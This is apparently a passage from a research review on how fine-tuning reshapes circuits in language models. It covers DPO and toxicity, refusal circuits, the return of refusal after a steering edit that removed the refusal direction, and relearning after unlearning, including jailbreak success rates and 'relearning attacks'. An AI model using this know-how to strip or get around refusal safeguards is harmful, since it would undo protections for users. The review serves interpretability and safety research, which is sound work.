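Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, suspected that fine-tuning preserves circuits mainly when a model can already do the task, so they chose arithmetic problems that Pythia-1.4B did badly. LoRA raised its accuracy from 18% to about 80% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 16% to 93% on number sequences. They ran EAP-IG before training and at ten later checkpoints, keeping the highest-scoring 5% of edges each time.

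The circuits were about as faithful before training as after it. Faithfulness was above 80% on most tasks at every checkpoint, and the one exception in the main results was 77.5%, for addition and subtraction before training. But these scores measure how closely a circuit reproduces its model's answers, whether or not those answers are correct. In a model that gets 18% of its sums right, a faithful circuit reproduces mostly wrong answers. Comparing the circuits from before and after training therefore compares a circuit for getting sums wrong with one for getting them right, and it would be surprising if the edges had stayed the same.

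To measure the change, Wang, Hu and colleagues counted the edges that entered or left the circuit between successive checkpoints, divided by the number in the initial circuit, and averaged over the n steps:

change rate = (1/n) Σₜ (changes from t to t+1) / S₀ × 100%

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes, and both kinds of change became rarer as training went on. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and in two larger models.

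A head drops out of a circuit only when it has no edges left, so the edges can change this much while the nodes stay the same. Suppose ten early heads and ten later heads have 100 possible edges between them, and a circuit keeps 30 of these, with three at every head. Training could replace all 30 with 30 others and leave every head in the circuit. Node overlap would then be 1 and edge overlap 0.

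Components in a circuit all read from the same residual stream, and the edges between them have no weights of their own. An edge's score changes when the sending component writes something different or when the receiving component becomes more sensitive to it, so a change to one head can alter dozens of edge scores. Apparent "rewiring" may therefore be little more than a few components changing what they write or respond to.

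The formula can also exaggerate the change. If 10 of a circuit's 100 edges are swapped for 10 others at one checkpoint and swapped back at the next, the rate is 20% for each step, even though the circuit ends up with the same edges as before. Edges with scores close to the cutoff are the most likely to switch back and forth like this.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) provides a baseline for how much a circuit's edges vary without any training. It studies anchoring, the tendency of a number in the prompt to pull an estimate towards it. Within one model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared 66% to 71% of their top edges. The circuits in base and instruction-tuned models shared 64% to 66%. By this measure, instruction tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than switching between a low and a high number did.

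Even when two circuits share few edges, those edges can be the most important ones. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that were retrained to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. In one pair of models, the circuits for naming the recipient of a gift had an edge overlap of only 0.19. Ablating the shared edges cut accuracy to 28%, while ablating the same number of unshared edges left it at 92%. On another task the overlap was only 0.008, so training does not always reuse a circuit.

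The best evidence that the edge changes matter comes from another experiment by Wang, Hu and colleagues. When they gave extra trainable parameters to the five layers where the most edges had changed, accuracy on sums up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they gave them to five random layers. The changed edges evidently help to identify layers where training is useful, though this result doesn't validate individual edges.

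The size of a circuit doesn't reliably show whether fine-tuning has built something new. Goat's circuit had more than twice as many heads as Llama's, but *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that LoRA training roughly halved the size of the circuits it examined. Either of two differences might explain the contrast: the studies used different search methods, and Goat was not trained on the task that Prakash and colleagues tested.

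### How preference training reduces toxicity

Small changes to many weights can have a large effect on behaviour, as Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT-2 medium to write less toxic text with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method uses pairs of better and worse answers, like ORPO, but compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version:

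loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)])

Here y₊ is the better answer and y₋ the worse one, π is the current model's probability of giving an answer, and π₀ is the frozen copy's. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point during training. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

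To see why, Lee and colleagues wrote the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ φ(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

The key vector kᵢ determines how strongly neuron i responds to the stream x, φ is the activation function, and the value vector vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the stream. Some value vectors promoted swear words and insults. DPO barely changed these vectors, and throughout the model the cosine similarity between old and new parameters was above 0.99. But the neurons with these value vectors became less active because earlier layers had shifted the stream away from their key vectors.

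Much of that shift came from neurons that were barely active. GPT-2's activation function gives such neurons a slightly negative value instead of zero, so a change to a neuron's value vector reaches the residual stream with its sign flipped. To use invented numbers, if a neuron has an activation of −0.05 and DPO changes its value vector by −0.02 along some direction, the neuron's output along that direction rises by 0.001. This is negligible for one neuron, but 2,000 such neurons would together add 2.

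Lee and colleagues checked whether the toxic neurons still worked after DPO by making seven of them ten times as sensitive. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about its original level. The neurons can therefore still produce toxic text, but DPO may not have worked by silencing them, since a tenfold increase might also overwhelm some other mechanism.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the silencing explanation directly (Andrew Lee is an author of both papers). They took the pre-DPO model and set only the toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations. If silencing these neurons were the main mechanism, toxicity should have fallen nearly as far as it did under DPO.

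| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The last column covers four much larger groups, which Yang and colleagues formed by sorting neurons by whether their value vectors point towards or away from a toxicity direction and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups reproduced most or all of the effect.

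Together, the four groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons in each model. The other neurons' contributions rose and cancelled part of the reduction. Patching only the neurons whose contributions fell would almost certainly reduce toxicity, if the direction used to measure toxicity was a good one. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against an explanation based on a few neurons, but much weaker evidence that the four groups are distinct mechanisms.

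Both papers found that DPO hardly changed the weights, and both suggest that it spreads small changes across the model because it penalises departures from the starting model. Lee and colleagues add that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no such penalty and might make larger, more local changes. If they are right, findings about DPO may not fully apply to the SFT runs in which Glass and colleagues' models recovered refusal.

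### Refusal circuits under different training methods

The training method also affects refusal. Nguyen and colleagues trained models with plain SFT, SFT with reasoning and ORPO. In all three architectures, the refusal directions from plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning.

Some components kept the same role whatever the training method. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention head with the largest effect after plain SFT, in layer 30, worked against refusal after all three methods. Its effect was −0.33 after plain SFT, −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. The components involved also depended on the architecture, as Qwen3-8B relied mainly on MLPs after every method, while Llama shifted from attention heads towards MLPs.

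In Gemma-2-9B, plain SFT and ORPO left refusal spread almost evenly over the components tested, with effects between 0.24 and 0.47. Rankings based on such small differences are unreliable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the rank correlation was only 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO, compared with 0.93 for SFT with reasoning. If refusal returned in a model like this, the top-ranked components might well differ even if the circuit had not changed.

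The three methods also left the models refusing to different degrees, which makes the circuits harder to compare. Jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's refusals, succeeded 44% of the time against the Gemma model trained with SFT and 3% against the one trained with ORPO. Some of the differences between the circuits may reflect how firmly each model refuses rather than the method used to train it.

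Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, used tiny two-layer transformers, which gave them more control. The models learned to copy either the first or the last token of a string, inferring which one from examples in the prompt. When a model had seen equal numbers of both tasks throughout training, both tasks used the second layer's attention. When one task had dominated early in training, one task relied mainly on that attention and the other mainly on the MLP.

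Bruijns and colleagues then trained the models to output a refusal token on one task while still doing the other. To trace the refusals, they patched activations from a prompt for the refused task into a matching prompt for the other task. In models with the shared pathway, patching the input to the second layer's attention keys triggered refusal, but patching the MLP did not. In models with more separate pathways, patching either attention or the MLP could trigger it. Fine-tuning had built refusal on the components that already carried the tasks. In the models with a shared pathway, refusal also spread to the task they were supposed to keep doing.

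These models had never refused before, and their refusals were a single token, so applying the result to a chat model is a large extrapolation. The equivalent in a chat model would be for fine-tuning to connect refusal to whatever already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing a refusal direction need not remove that distinction, particularly if harmfulness has a separate direction, as Zhao and colleagues found.

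### What to expect in a steered model

Fine-tuning can reuse existing components, make small changes spread across the model, and change the edges between components, all at the same time. In the hint-following models, the same heads stayed in use while attention changed across several earlier layers, which must also have changed what passed along the edges into those heads.

In Glass and colleagues' Llama models, fine-tuning seems most likely to start by reusing existing circuits. The edit removed what components write along the refusal direction, but it left intact the weights that late components use to read the residual stream and much of what earlier layers compute about the request. Fine-tuning would then mainly have to reconnect the earlier layers' computation to the late components, either by learning small new weights that write along the old direction or by using a different direction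 that the late components also respond to. This is inferred from intact circuits, and the retraining of deliberately damaged mechanisms is a closer comparison.

Reconnecting them might not take many refusals. Gupta, Zhang and Jin fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. In chat format, the model then followed hints at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples, largely through the same heads. If refusal behaves like hint-following, the ordinary answers in Glass and colleagues' SFT data could have revived some refusal on their own. The comparison is loose, however, because the hint-following heads were intact and the model only had to start using them in a new format.

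Small changes spread across many neurons would be the hardest to trace. An offset produced by thousands of barely active neurons need not resemble the original weights along the refusal direction. The nearly perpendicular rows reported by Glass and colleagues fit this pattern, but random drift would look much the same. Patching a few top components from the recovered model into the steered one might restore very little refusal, just as patching 256 toxic neurons explained about 3% of DPO's effect in Llama. Failing to find a compact recovery circuit would therefore not rule out such a change.

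The old circuit could still be faithful after recovery but no longer necessary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed the circuit for naming a gift's recipient through the training of OLMo-2-1B. The circuit scored between 50% and 70% on the paper's measure of necessity until the end of the main training stage, but 9% to 13% after a further stage on curated data. Researchers would therefore have to ablate the old refusal circuit in the recovered model and see whether refusal disappears. They should also patch components that oppose refusal, such as the layer-30 head in Nguyen and colleagues' Llama models.

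## Damaged mechanisms that were retrained

A steered model begins fine-tuning with one of its mechanisms already disrupted. Several groups of researchers have studied a similar situation by breaking a mechanism in a small model, training the model until the behaviour came back, and checking which parts then produced it. The original parts mostly resumed their original functions if the damage had left them in place, but if the researchers had deleted them, the behaviour moved to other parts, some of which already did something similar. A steering edit doesn't closely resemble either kind of damage, so it is not obvious which result should apply to recovered refusal.

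### A circuit trained to give the wrong name

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, used GPT-2 small and the task on which Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup heads. In "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Rebecca", the model has to supply the last word, the indirect object. Besides the name movers and their backups, the circuit contains several other kinds of attention head:

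- Duplicate token heads notice that "Mark" has appeared before. Previous token heads and induction heads detect the same repetition in two steps.
- S-inhibition heads use this information to turn the name movers away from "Mark", the subject.
- Negative name movers attend to the indirect object, as the name movers do, but lower its logit.

Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on three corrupted datasets of 6,360 sentences each. In the first, Name Moving, every sentence ended with a name that had not appeared before ("Mark gave flowers to Stephanie"). In the second, Subject Duplication, every sentence ended with the subject ("Mark gave flowers to Mark"). The third changed the second mention of the subject ("Tim gave flowers to Rebecca"). Fine-tuning on it had no noticeable effect on the circuit, perhaps because copying "Rebecca" still gave the right answer.

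After three epochs (passes through the data) of training on Name Moving, the model barely preferred the right name. On one prompt, the correct answer, "Mary", had a logit of 21.70, while "Elizabeth", which was not in the prompt, had 21.40. The name movers had stopped copying the indirect object. Chhabra and colleagues traced the fault to the S-inhibition heads, which now directed the name movers away from both names in the prompt.

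Subject Duplication did more damage. In five epochs, the correct name's average lead over the subject fell from 3.55 logits to −11.06. The name movers now copied the subject, and the negative name movers now suppressed it, although this worked against the new training data. The S-inhibition heads had lost nearly all their influence. Cross-model patching traced most of the damage to heads already in the circuit, and some to a few heads outside it, including one that had started to copy the subject.

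### What came back after clean training

Chhabra and colleagues then trained the corrupted models on correct sentences. Performance recovered, and the heads returned to their old roles. The name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), for example, attended to the indirect object again and copied it more strongly than in the original model. They also searched for circuits again in the retrained models. The circuits they found accounted for 95% of the model's logit difference after Name Moving and 96% after Subject Duplication, compared with 87% for the original circuit in the original model.

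These percentages don't show how much of the old circuit returned. Running only the original circuit's heads in the retrained model would be a more direct test. Chhabra and colleagues report that test for an intact GPT-2 small fine-tuned on correct sentences, but not for the models they had corrupted first. After three epochs of fine-tuning, the intact model's original heads produced about 9.3 of the circuit's 11.5 logits, and newly added heads produced the other 2.2.

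Training the intact model also changed what some of the original heads did. L10H10 began as a backup name mover, but after three epochs it behaved like an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution to the right answer had risen from 0.4 to 1.8 logits. When a backup head changes in this way in a damaged model, training alone may therefore be the cause. Ordinary training on the task might also have added the new heads found in the retrained models' circuits. The same problem would arise with a steered model, so to attribute a new component to the edit, researchers would need an unedited model that had gone through the same fine-tuning.

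The results were similar on a task that depends more on MLPs. Given "The war lasted from the year 1717 to the year 17", the model should choose a number above 17. Chhabra and colleagues score the model by subtracting the total probability of earlier years from that of later years. Training on sentences in which wars ended before they began lowered the score to −97%. Most attention heads dropped out of the circuit, and the MLP in layer 9 began to favour earlier years. After three epochs of training on correct sentences, the score was 94%, the lost heads had returned to the circuit, and the MLP favoured later years again. The circuit alone achieved 88% of the total probability difference.

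On both tasks, the old mechanism largely returned, in that the same components performed the same functions. Which parts change in training may still depend on the kind of circuit. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that circuits made up mostly of attention heads change drastically when a model's parameters are updated, whereas MLP circuits change much less. The circuit for names consists almost entirely of attention heads, but Nguyen and colleagues found that refusal in Qwen3-8B relies mainly on MLPs.

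### A concept that moved after pruning

In the earlier study *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) deleted neurons from three small models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) that they had fine-tuned to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all neurons by how differently each responded to location names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained each model on the labelling task.

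Pruning cut DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect labeller, from 0.937 to 0.034. The score recovered quickly with retraining, reaching 0.915 after two epochs and 0.928 after eight.

It is less clear that the pruning removed the concept of a location in particular. DistilBERT became almost useless at labelling names of every kind, as expected after losing half its neurons. In DistilGPT2, pruning the location neurons lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking evidently did not identify the neurons that mattered most in DistilGPT2.

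Lo and colleagues then checked which layers now represented the concept. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to locations fell from 22% to 9%, and layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, these neurons were then spread fairly evenly across the layers. Lo and colleagues also report a shift to earlier layers in DistilGPT2, but their figures for the unpruned model are inconsistent. The last layer has 26% of the location neurons in one comparison and 7% in another. DistilBERT therefore provides the best evidence for the shift.

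Some neurons took on the pruned concept, locations, without losing what they had represented before. Before pruning, neuron 4148 in DistilBERT responded most strongly to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After pruning and eight epochs of retraining, its top five were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn locations because they already responded to something related, though they warn that the link between old and new concepts is loose.

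The function returned here, but different neurons performed it. If refusal recovered in the same way, it might appear in components that already represented something close to refusal and still do. A component like this could easily be overlooked because it has an obvious earlier function.

### Capabilities under a wrapper

Sometimes a behaviour disappears although the mechanism behind it is almost untouched. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) describe this case in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. Suppose pretraining gives a model a capability f, such as counting a certain letter. Fine-tuning may leave f alone and add a small transformation g, called a wrapper, so that the model outputs g(f(x)). The model then appears to have lost the capability, but removing g would restore the behaviour.

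Jain and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so that they could be sure which capability the model had. The compiled model counted how often "a" appeared in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some training sets, the number of b's was always the number of a's plus a constant, so the model could keep counting a's and add the constant.

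That is largely what it did. At a medium learning rate, the model trained only on strings that followed the pattern was right on 98% of test strings that also followed it and 0.2% of those that did not. It still attended to the a's. In models trained this way, deleting a single weight could raise accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. Further training at a very low learning rate also easily revived the old capability. But the same method failed after fine-tuning at a learning rate ten times higher, so fine-tuning can also destroy the mechanism.

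Jain and colleagues also found wrappers in small transformers that had learned to count from examples. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the original skill. Further training restored it in 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included plenty of examples of the new task, and in about 3,000 if it had not. A comparison model that had first learned to count a different letter needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. In their abstract, Jain and colleagues describe revival after "only a few gradient steps", which understates the number of steps in the slower cases.

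Of the models they tested, the closest to a chat model had 91 million parameters and was trained on children's stories. They fine-tuned it to stop writing plot twists, then trained it to write them again. One version was trained on prompts that asked for a twist, followed by stories without one. The table compares that version with a control model that was never trained on a story with a twist.

| Training steps on stories with twists | Twists trained away | Never saw twists |
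|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models started at the same level, but the one that had once written twists relearned them much faster, so something useful must have survived. By 3,000 steps both wrote about as many twists, so measuring only at the end of training would have missed the difference. Glass and colleagues' study lacks a control like this, so nobody knows whether refusal returned faster in their edited models than it would have from scratch.

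However, the speed of a revival does not show how training restored the capability. Jain and colleagues show that removing the wrapper is enough to restore it, but further training might also work around the wrapper and leave it in place. In the steered models, the edit stayed in place.

### Retracing the damage

In some networks, recovery clearly does retrace the damage. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks that detect clauses, which are combinations of inputs that must all be switched on. Each clause leaves a readable pattern in the first layer's weights. The researchers removed one clause from a trained network, fine-tuned the network again, and compared two changes in the weights for that clause: d₀, the difference between the erased and the original network, and d_f, the change during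 the later fine-tuning. They then computed

parallel fraction = ‖part of d_f parallel to d₀‖ / ‖d_f‖

In networks where the target clause had been removed by subtracting a weight change, the fraction for that clause was between 0.97 and 1.00, even when the fine-tuning data contained only other clauses. With four weights per clause, a random change would average about 0.42.

Glass and colleagues' fully ablated models gave almost the opposite result. The closest equivalent of the parallel fraction in those models is the cosine between the new and original rows along the refusal direction, which averaged 0.071.

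The amount of damage may explain part of the contrast. The subtraction barely changed the pattern of weights in Kodama and colleagues' networks (the cosine distance was less than 0.02), so the old solution was close by. They also removed the clause more drastically, by training a new network to imitate the old one on everything else. The new weights did not resemble the old ones. Training on the missing clause alone restored it in a median of 17 epochs, but training on all the clauses together never restored it within 60. In Glass and colleagues' models, refusal came back even though only about one training answer in a thousand was a refusal. That looks more like reviving surviving machinery than learning from scratch, although a two-layer network is a very distant comparison for a language model.

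Removed material returns easily in larger models too. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Yi-6B to forget a set of texts. With one method, accuracy on those texts fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate, and a single pass of retraining on them brought it back to about 77%. The model's internal representations had stayed largely intact. Repeating the unlearning with aggressive settings could make the loss permanent, but usually ruined the rest of the model too. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of a model's representations, and relearning reverses those changes first.

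The form of the training text can matter as well. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared two sets of retraining texts, one with the same sentence structure as the forgotten texts and one that matched the test questions. The first set revived far more of the forgotten content, and almost all of it was back after about 24 steps. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so perhaps a small number of them in the data can restore much of the behaviour.

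### How a steering edit differs

The kind of damage affects what later training can do about it. In the table, d is the refusal direction.

| Damage | What it does | What it leaves | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training (Chhabra and colleagues) | Shifts many weights | Every component, with altered behaviour | Mostly the old heads in their old roles |
| Pruning (Lo and colleagues) | Deletes half the neurons | Other neurons, some with related concepts | The concept, in different neurons |
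| Wrapper (Jain and colleagues) | Adds a small transformation | The capability underneath | The old capability, by an untraced route |
| Projection edit (Glass and colleagues) | Stops every output matrix writing along d | All other directions, and the weights that read d | Much of the refusal, by an unknown route |

Corrupted training is the easiest to reverse because training caused the damage. The weights moved a fairly short way from a good solution, and training on correct examples moves them back. Chhabra and colleagues also retrained only on data from the task. A projection edit is made algebraically, without training, so there is no particular reason for training to reverse it.

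The mathematics of a training step shows why. Suppose a component has inner activations z, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, one training token changes the component's row along d by

Δ(dᵀW) = −η(dᵀg)zᵀ

If later components still respond to d, dᵀg is generally not zero, so training can start writing along d again. But each token's update is a multiple of z, so over many tokens the new row becomes a weighted sum of the activations in the fine-tuning data. It will resemble the old row only if the old row resembled those activations. Training could therefore restore some of the signal along d while leaving the edit almost untouched. Optimisers used in practice rescale these steps, so the formula is only a guide.

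Pruning forces a behaviour to move, but the projection edit does so only in a limited sense. Lo and colleagues' "neurons" seem to be the individual entries of each layer's output vector, since their numbering fits seven sets of 768 in DistilBERT. If so, the pruning blocked many directions, each at a single layer, and an earlier layer could take over. The projection edit blocks one direction at every layer, so an earlier layer can't carry the refusal signal in that direction. The signal can still move to another direction, and the result on primed neurons suggests that a related one, such as the direction for harmfulness, would be the easiest to use.

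The wrapper experiments fit the expectation that recovered refusal reuses many of the old components, and they suggest that refusal should return quickly. They provide little evidence about whether those components pass information along d again or along something else.

Apart from the studies of forgetting, which did not trace circuits, all of this evidence comes from small models, which have far fewer components that could take over from damaged ones. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, while Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024. The small models also performed narrow tasks with one clearly right answer, such as a name, a number or a label. Refusal in a chat model involves several directions and can be worded in many ways, so a large model could recover it differently on different requests.

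## Comparing two models feature by feature

Most of the circuits described so far treat an attention head or a whole MLP as a single component. An MLP in a model of 8 billion parameters contains thousands of neurons and contributes to almost every behaviour. It could stay in the refusal circuit after fine-tuning even if completely different neurons inside it now supported refusal. Counting edges doesn't help much, because an edge shows that one component affects another but not what passes between them. Transcoder adapters, crosscoders and Circuit-Diff compare models in smaller units, called features. No published study seems to have applied any of them to a model that was steered and then fine-tuned, so we can only infer what they would show there.

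### Features and attribution graphs

Single neurons are the obvious smaller unit, but many respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. One likely reason, according to Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in *Circuit Tracing*, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this makes circuits through MLPs hard to analyse in detail.

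The sparse autoencoders that McKenzie and colleagues used can find features in an activation, but they don't show how an MLP computed them. A transcoder does, because it learns to imitate the MLP:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

T(x) = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, a lists the feature activations, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. Training rewards a close match to the MLP's output and penalises active features, so only a few are active on each token. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

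The method builds an attribution graph for a single prompt from these features. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the output logits and "error nodes", which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The strength of an edge is the sending feature's activation times a weight. If a feature with activation 3 has a weight of 0.5 onto a refusal feature, and another with activation 2 has a weight of −0.25, they contribute 1.5 and −0.5, for a total input of 1. The contributions can be summed this way only because the method freezes the attention weights and normalisation at their values for that prompt.

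The graph therefore shows what attention heads copied but not why they attended where they did. This may not matter much for refusal, since Cheng and colleagues found that steering hardly depended on attention weights, though that could change in a partially edited model. Error nodes are probably a bigger problem. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request containing words with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, and they could not find out what had activated the refusal features.

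It is also unclear how much transcoders add. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", and Ameisen and colleagues themselves suggest plain neurons as a workable alternative.

### Learning only what fine-tuning changed

An ordinary transcoder has to describe everything an MLP does, most of which may be the same before and after fine-tuning. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, train one on the difference alone. They freeze the MLP from before fine-tuning and run a small transcoder beside it, so that in each layer

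MLP_before(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_after(x)

All other weights, including those of the attention layers, come from the fine-tuned model. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version trained on the written reasoning of a larger model. Their adapters had 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, and training minimised the sum of four losses:

1. The output loss measures how far the next-token probabilities differ from the fine-tuned model's.
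2. The hidden-state loss measures the distance between the two models' residual streams after each layer.
3. The bridging loss takes the stream from one model partway through, passes it into the remaining layers of the other, and measures how far the resulting output differs from the fine-tuned model's. It does this in both directions.
4. The sparsity loss penalises each feature's activation, multiplied by the length of its decoder vector.

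The bridging loss is included because two streams can be numerically close and still differ in something later layers depend on. When Hu and colleagues left it out, the streams remained close, but the output got worse when they replaced some of the fine-tuned model's layers with adapter layers. This would matter for refusal too, since a small part of the stream may determine whether a model refuses.

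An adapter can explain only changes in MLPs. To check that these changes mattered, Hu and colleagues built a hybrid that combined the old MLPs with the rest of the fine-tuned model, without an adapter. They also trained the hybrid's MLPs directly, without requiring sparsity, to see how close any adapter could get with the same data. The table shows how often each model's top next token differed from the reasoning model's.

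| Model | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.2% |
| Hybrid | 28.5% |
| Sparsest adapter (0.1 active features per layer and token) | 13.6% |
| Densest adapter (10 active features) | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with retrained MLPs | 8.5% |

On four reasoning benchmarks, the adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning, and their answers were about as long as the reasoning model's. The hybrid gave short answers and showed little sign of reasoning.

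Hu and colleagues conclude that changes outside the MLPs are not enough to produce reasoning. That is probably right, but 32% of the hybrid's answers broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% of the reasoning model's, so some of the hybrid's failure may come from combining parts that were never trained together. The hybrid also does not show that the attention changes were unnecessary, because every adapter ran with the fine-tuned attention layers. The opposite hybrid, with fine-tuned MLPs and the original attention layers, would have tested that.

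### Tracing the word "wait"

Hu and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 features from one adapter by the text that activated them. About 48% seemed to concern general language and 37% mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% were directly related to behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as doubting or checking an answer. Hu and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of reasoning training comes from better subject knowledge. However, the number of features in a category is a poor measure of the category's effect on behaviour.

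For example, reasoning models often write "wait" and reconsider, sometimes after reaching the right answer. An attribution graph for one such case led mainly to output features, which promoted words such as "wait" and "hmm", and template features, which responded only to fixed positions in the prompt's formatting. Hu and colleagues found no features that checked the answer, and the proposed answer contributed almost nothing to "wait".

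They then searched the whole adapter and found 4,812 output features and 811 template features, about 2.4% of the total. They removed these from the adapter, or added them to the hybrid on their own:

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without output features | 1.5 |
| Without output or template features | 0.5 |
| Hybrid | near 0 |
| Hybrid with template features | 0.2 |
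| Hybrid with output features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both | 8.2 |

Removing both groups also cut the average answer from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed the same on three benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the hardest benchmark, AIME 2025.

Hu and colleagues selected the output features for promoting words like "wait", so these features were bound to matter for that word. The additions to the hybrid are more informative. Adding both groups had several times the effect of adding either alone, so the template features evidently help to activate the output features. Hu and colleagues also suppressed both groups in the actual reasoning model, but only at half strength, because full strength made the text incoherent. The answers still became shorter and slightly less accurate.

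To study recovery, researchers could train an adapter on the difference between a steered model and the same model after fine-tuning. They would look for features that promote refusal and check whether those features' decoder vectors have a substantial component along the old refusal direction. If so, fine-tuning would have at least partly restored that direction. If fine-tuning had instead learned a constant push towards refusal, like the one Wang, Engels and colleagues found for risky choices, it might appear as features active on every prompt, perhaps on formatting tokens.

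The hybrid should come first, because if the steered MLPs refuse harmful requests as soon as they are combined with the fine-tuned attention layers, the pathway may not involve MLP changes, and an adapter could miss it. The adapter's training text also matters. Refusals were rare in Glass and colleagues' data, and an adapter trained on a similar mixture might use its few active features for other changes.

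A compact result could also be misleading. Recovered refusal might come from tiny changes across thousands of neurons, as the fall in toxicity under DPO did. An adapter might still combine these changes into one feature, because a single decoder vector can represent their sum. The feature would usefully describe the effect, but it would not correspond to any single part of the real model.

### Crosscoders and concepts that only look new

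Instead of learning the difference between MLPs, a crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for the activations of both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give each feature one shared activation fⱼ but a separate decoder vector in each model. Leaving out constants, the reconstructions are

h_before ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ pⱼ and h_after ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ qⱼ

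If pⱼ is close to zero and qⱼ is not, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand features appeared to be specific to each model. Most features were shared and pointed the same way in both. A few thousand shared features pointed in quite different directions in the two models, which may mean that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

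Many of the "new" features may be artefacts of the training loss. The original crosscoder penalises fⱼ(‖pⱼ‖ + ‖qⱼ‖), known as an L1 penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look unique to one model.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the fine-tuned model's activation and 0.15 to the earlier model's, the feature's activation is fixed at 1, and the penalty is 0.4 per unit of decoder length. For a true contribution c, the length r that minimises (c − r)² + 0.4r is c − 0.2, or zero if that is negative. The fine-tuned decoder vector then has length 0.8 and the earlier one has length 0, even though the earlier model also had the concept.

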